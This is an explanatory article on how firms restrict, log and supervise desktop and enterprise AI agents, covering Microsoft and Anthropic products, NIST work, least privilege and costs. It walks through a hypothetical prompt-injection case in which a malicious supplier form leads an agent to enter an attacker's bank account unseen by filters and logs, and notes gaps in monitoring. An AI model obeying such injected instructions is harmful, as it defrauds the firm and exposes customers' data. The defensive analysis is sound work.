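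Microsoft's network service can also single out traffic from agents that run on employees' machines. Microsoft's *How to manage the Internet Access profile* (2026) gives the command-line versions of GitHub Copilot and Claude as examples, and explains that a company can route their traffic through Microsoft's filter while another vendor handles the rest.

These tools can limit what an agent on a laptop may do, and they let the company find and switch off the agents it knows about. But an agent that operates the desktop still runs in the employee's session, so an attacker who hijacked the agent in the supplier example could reach the payroll site through the clerk's browser.

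Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* describes three approaches (lockdown, controlled and open) that the company has heard about in conversations with security teams deploying Cowork. It suggests lockdown for regulated industries and for organisations without administrators' controls. Harmonic Security is a vendor, and its conversations can't show how many companies choose each approach.

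### What the records contain

If the agent changes a supplier's bank account when the clerk asked only for a new address, the firm needs to find out who did what. Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents records the prompt, the tools the agent used and the outcome. The sign-in log lists the clerk and the agent separately, and other logs cover security alerts and access to data. An investigator could see from these that the clerk never asked for the change, but would need a record of what was on the screen to work out whether the agent misread the form or obeyed an attacker.

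For agents built in Copilot Studio, the company chooses how much of the agent's activity to log. Microsoft's *Computer-using agents now deliver more secure UI automation* lists three levels of logging: all data, data without screenshots, and minimal. Leaving out the screenshots protects the privacy of whoever appears in them but makes the agent's clicks hard to interpret. The company can keep the logs for any period from seven days to indefinitely. Seven days would probably be too short for investigating the supplier fraud, which the company may discover only when the real supplier complains about an unpaid invoice a month later.

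Anthropic's records of Cowork's activity have improved a great deal within a year. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026) told customers that this activity appeared in neither the audit logs nor the data exports, and that they shouldn't enable Cowork for regulated work if they needed an audit trail.

By August, Enterprise customers could retrieve the sessions through the Compliance API, an interface that investigators and auditors use to fetch records. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a transcript of each session with the prompts, replies, agent's tool activity, user's verified identity and timestamps. The feature was in beta and did not cover some versions of Claude Code, including the web version, or sessions run through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds.

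Companies can also send a live stream of Cowork's events to their own monitoring software. According to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, the events show which files the agent read or changed and whether a person or the system approved each action. This would help an employer decide whether an employee was careless. Anthropic says the stream doesn't replace audit logging for compliance.

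American law (HIPAA) normally requires a company that handles patients' records for a hospital to sign a contract, called a business associate agreement, in which it accepts certain duties. As of 27 November 2026, Anthropic's agreement covers Cowork only in the desktop app, and only after the customer applies a special configuration that prevents Cowork from running in the cloud or using its built-in browser. A hospital can still turn Cowork on without that configuration, but the agreement won't cover it.

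Records differ between Claude products. Claude in Slack acts through its own service accounts, and Harmonic Security reports that the Compliance API doesn't cover it and that no single log lists every action. The best evidence is in the logs of the services it connects to. Its access also depends on the channel, not on who is asking. If the finance team connects the accounting program to a channel and later adds a contractor, the contractor may be able to get figures from Claude that they aren't allowed to see in the accounting program.

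### What official bodies advise

The American standards institute NIST is still working out what to recommend on agents' accounts. On 5 February 2026, it published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST asks companies and public bodies how organisations should identify agents, verify them and control what they can do. NIST also proposes a project to adapt the systems companies already use to manage people's accounts.

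NIST's concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference session on 10 November about the feedback and NIST's next steps. Galluzzo is one of the concept paper's four authors. A concept paper sets no requirements, so a vendor can't cite this one as proof that its agent accounts are secure. The NIST centre running the project builds reference designs from products already on the market, so its next publication may well be a worked example that companies can copy.

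Singapore's regulator IMDA already recommends least privilege, as Microsoft does for Copilot Studio. A company can apply the principle without waiting for a standard, but it still has to decide how much access to allow for each task.

### An agent misled inside its own permissions

In the supplier example, the attacker doesn't need to leave the isolated machine. The form could give a new bank account as well as a new address. The agent has permission to edit supplier records, so it enters both, and the firm pays the supplier's next invoices to the attacker. All the traffic goes to permitted servers, so the network filter doesn't block it, and the log shows the right agent using the right program.

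The same problem arises when an agent that answers customers' questions can read the whole customer database of, say, 50,000 records. A hostile email could lead it to put another customer's details in its reply. A specialist quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft's new cloud PCs place AI agents under enterprise controls* worries more about agents misusing data they can access than about new tricks for getting round a model's rules.

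A firm can narrow the access further by letting the agent open only the record of the customer who wrote. A hijack would then reach one record instead of 50,000. Old software often can't do this because it gives each account either the whole database or nothing. The firm could instead cap the number of records the agent opens. If an ordinary day's work takes 40 records and the cap is 60, copying the whole database would take

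50,000 / 60 ≈ 833 days

This gives the firm time to notice, but it doesn't protect the 60 customers whose records the attacker wants most.

For changes that move money, a person can check the facts outside the agent's reach. A clerk who gets a request to change a supplier's bank account could call the supplier on a number the firm already had, which the attacker doesn't control. Only comparing the form with the screen won't catch a fraudulent request, because the two will match.

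The product may not make this kind of supervision easy. In Copilot Studio, a company can name a reviewer who gets an email if the agent detects potentially harmful instructions, and the run stops if nobody answers in time. But Microsoft warns that a reviewer who didn't start the run probably can't see what the agent did, and so can't judge the request properly. The false bank account might not trigger an email, since it doesn't look like an instruction. One of Microsoft's own sample tasks tells the agent to copy an invoice into a form and submit it with "no confirmation needed", so a false invoice could also be submitted without anyone confirming it.

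### What each restriction costs

The supplier agent can no longer look in the clerk's mail to see whether the supplier mentioned the move, ask a colleague on chat, or check the address on the supplier's website, so if the form is unclear, it has to return the job to the clerk. A personal agent like OpenClaw could try all three, which makes it more useful and more dangerous.

Memory is harder to preserve safely. Because the machine resets after each session, the agent loses what it has learned, such as that a certain supplier always fills in the form wrongly. Microsoft advises developers to save progress outside the machine, mainly so that work survives an interruption. A firm could store the agent's notes the same way, but any false note from a malicious form would also survive the reset. The firm has to accept that risk, give up the agent's memory, or have someone check the notes.

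The machine itself is cheap. Licensing School's *GA of Windows 365 for Agents* lists a price of $0.40 per hour of use, plus $5 a month for a machine that is always available. If the firm updates 300 supplier records a month and each takes five minutes, the machine runs for 25 hours and costs $15, not including any charge for the model.

Setting up the access costs more, because someone has to create the account, choose its permissions, list the network addresses, test the agent and decide which changes need a phone call. Suppose this takes 20 hours of staff time, and the agent then saves five minutes per task. The firm recovers the time after

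20 × 60 / 5 = 240 tasks

At 300 supplier updates a month, that takes less than a month. For an errand that one employee does twice a month, it would take ten years, so the firm would never set it up. Many of the errands people give their personal agents are like this. An employee who wants help with them has to do without or use an agent with broader access than any one errand needs.
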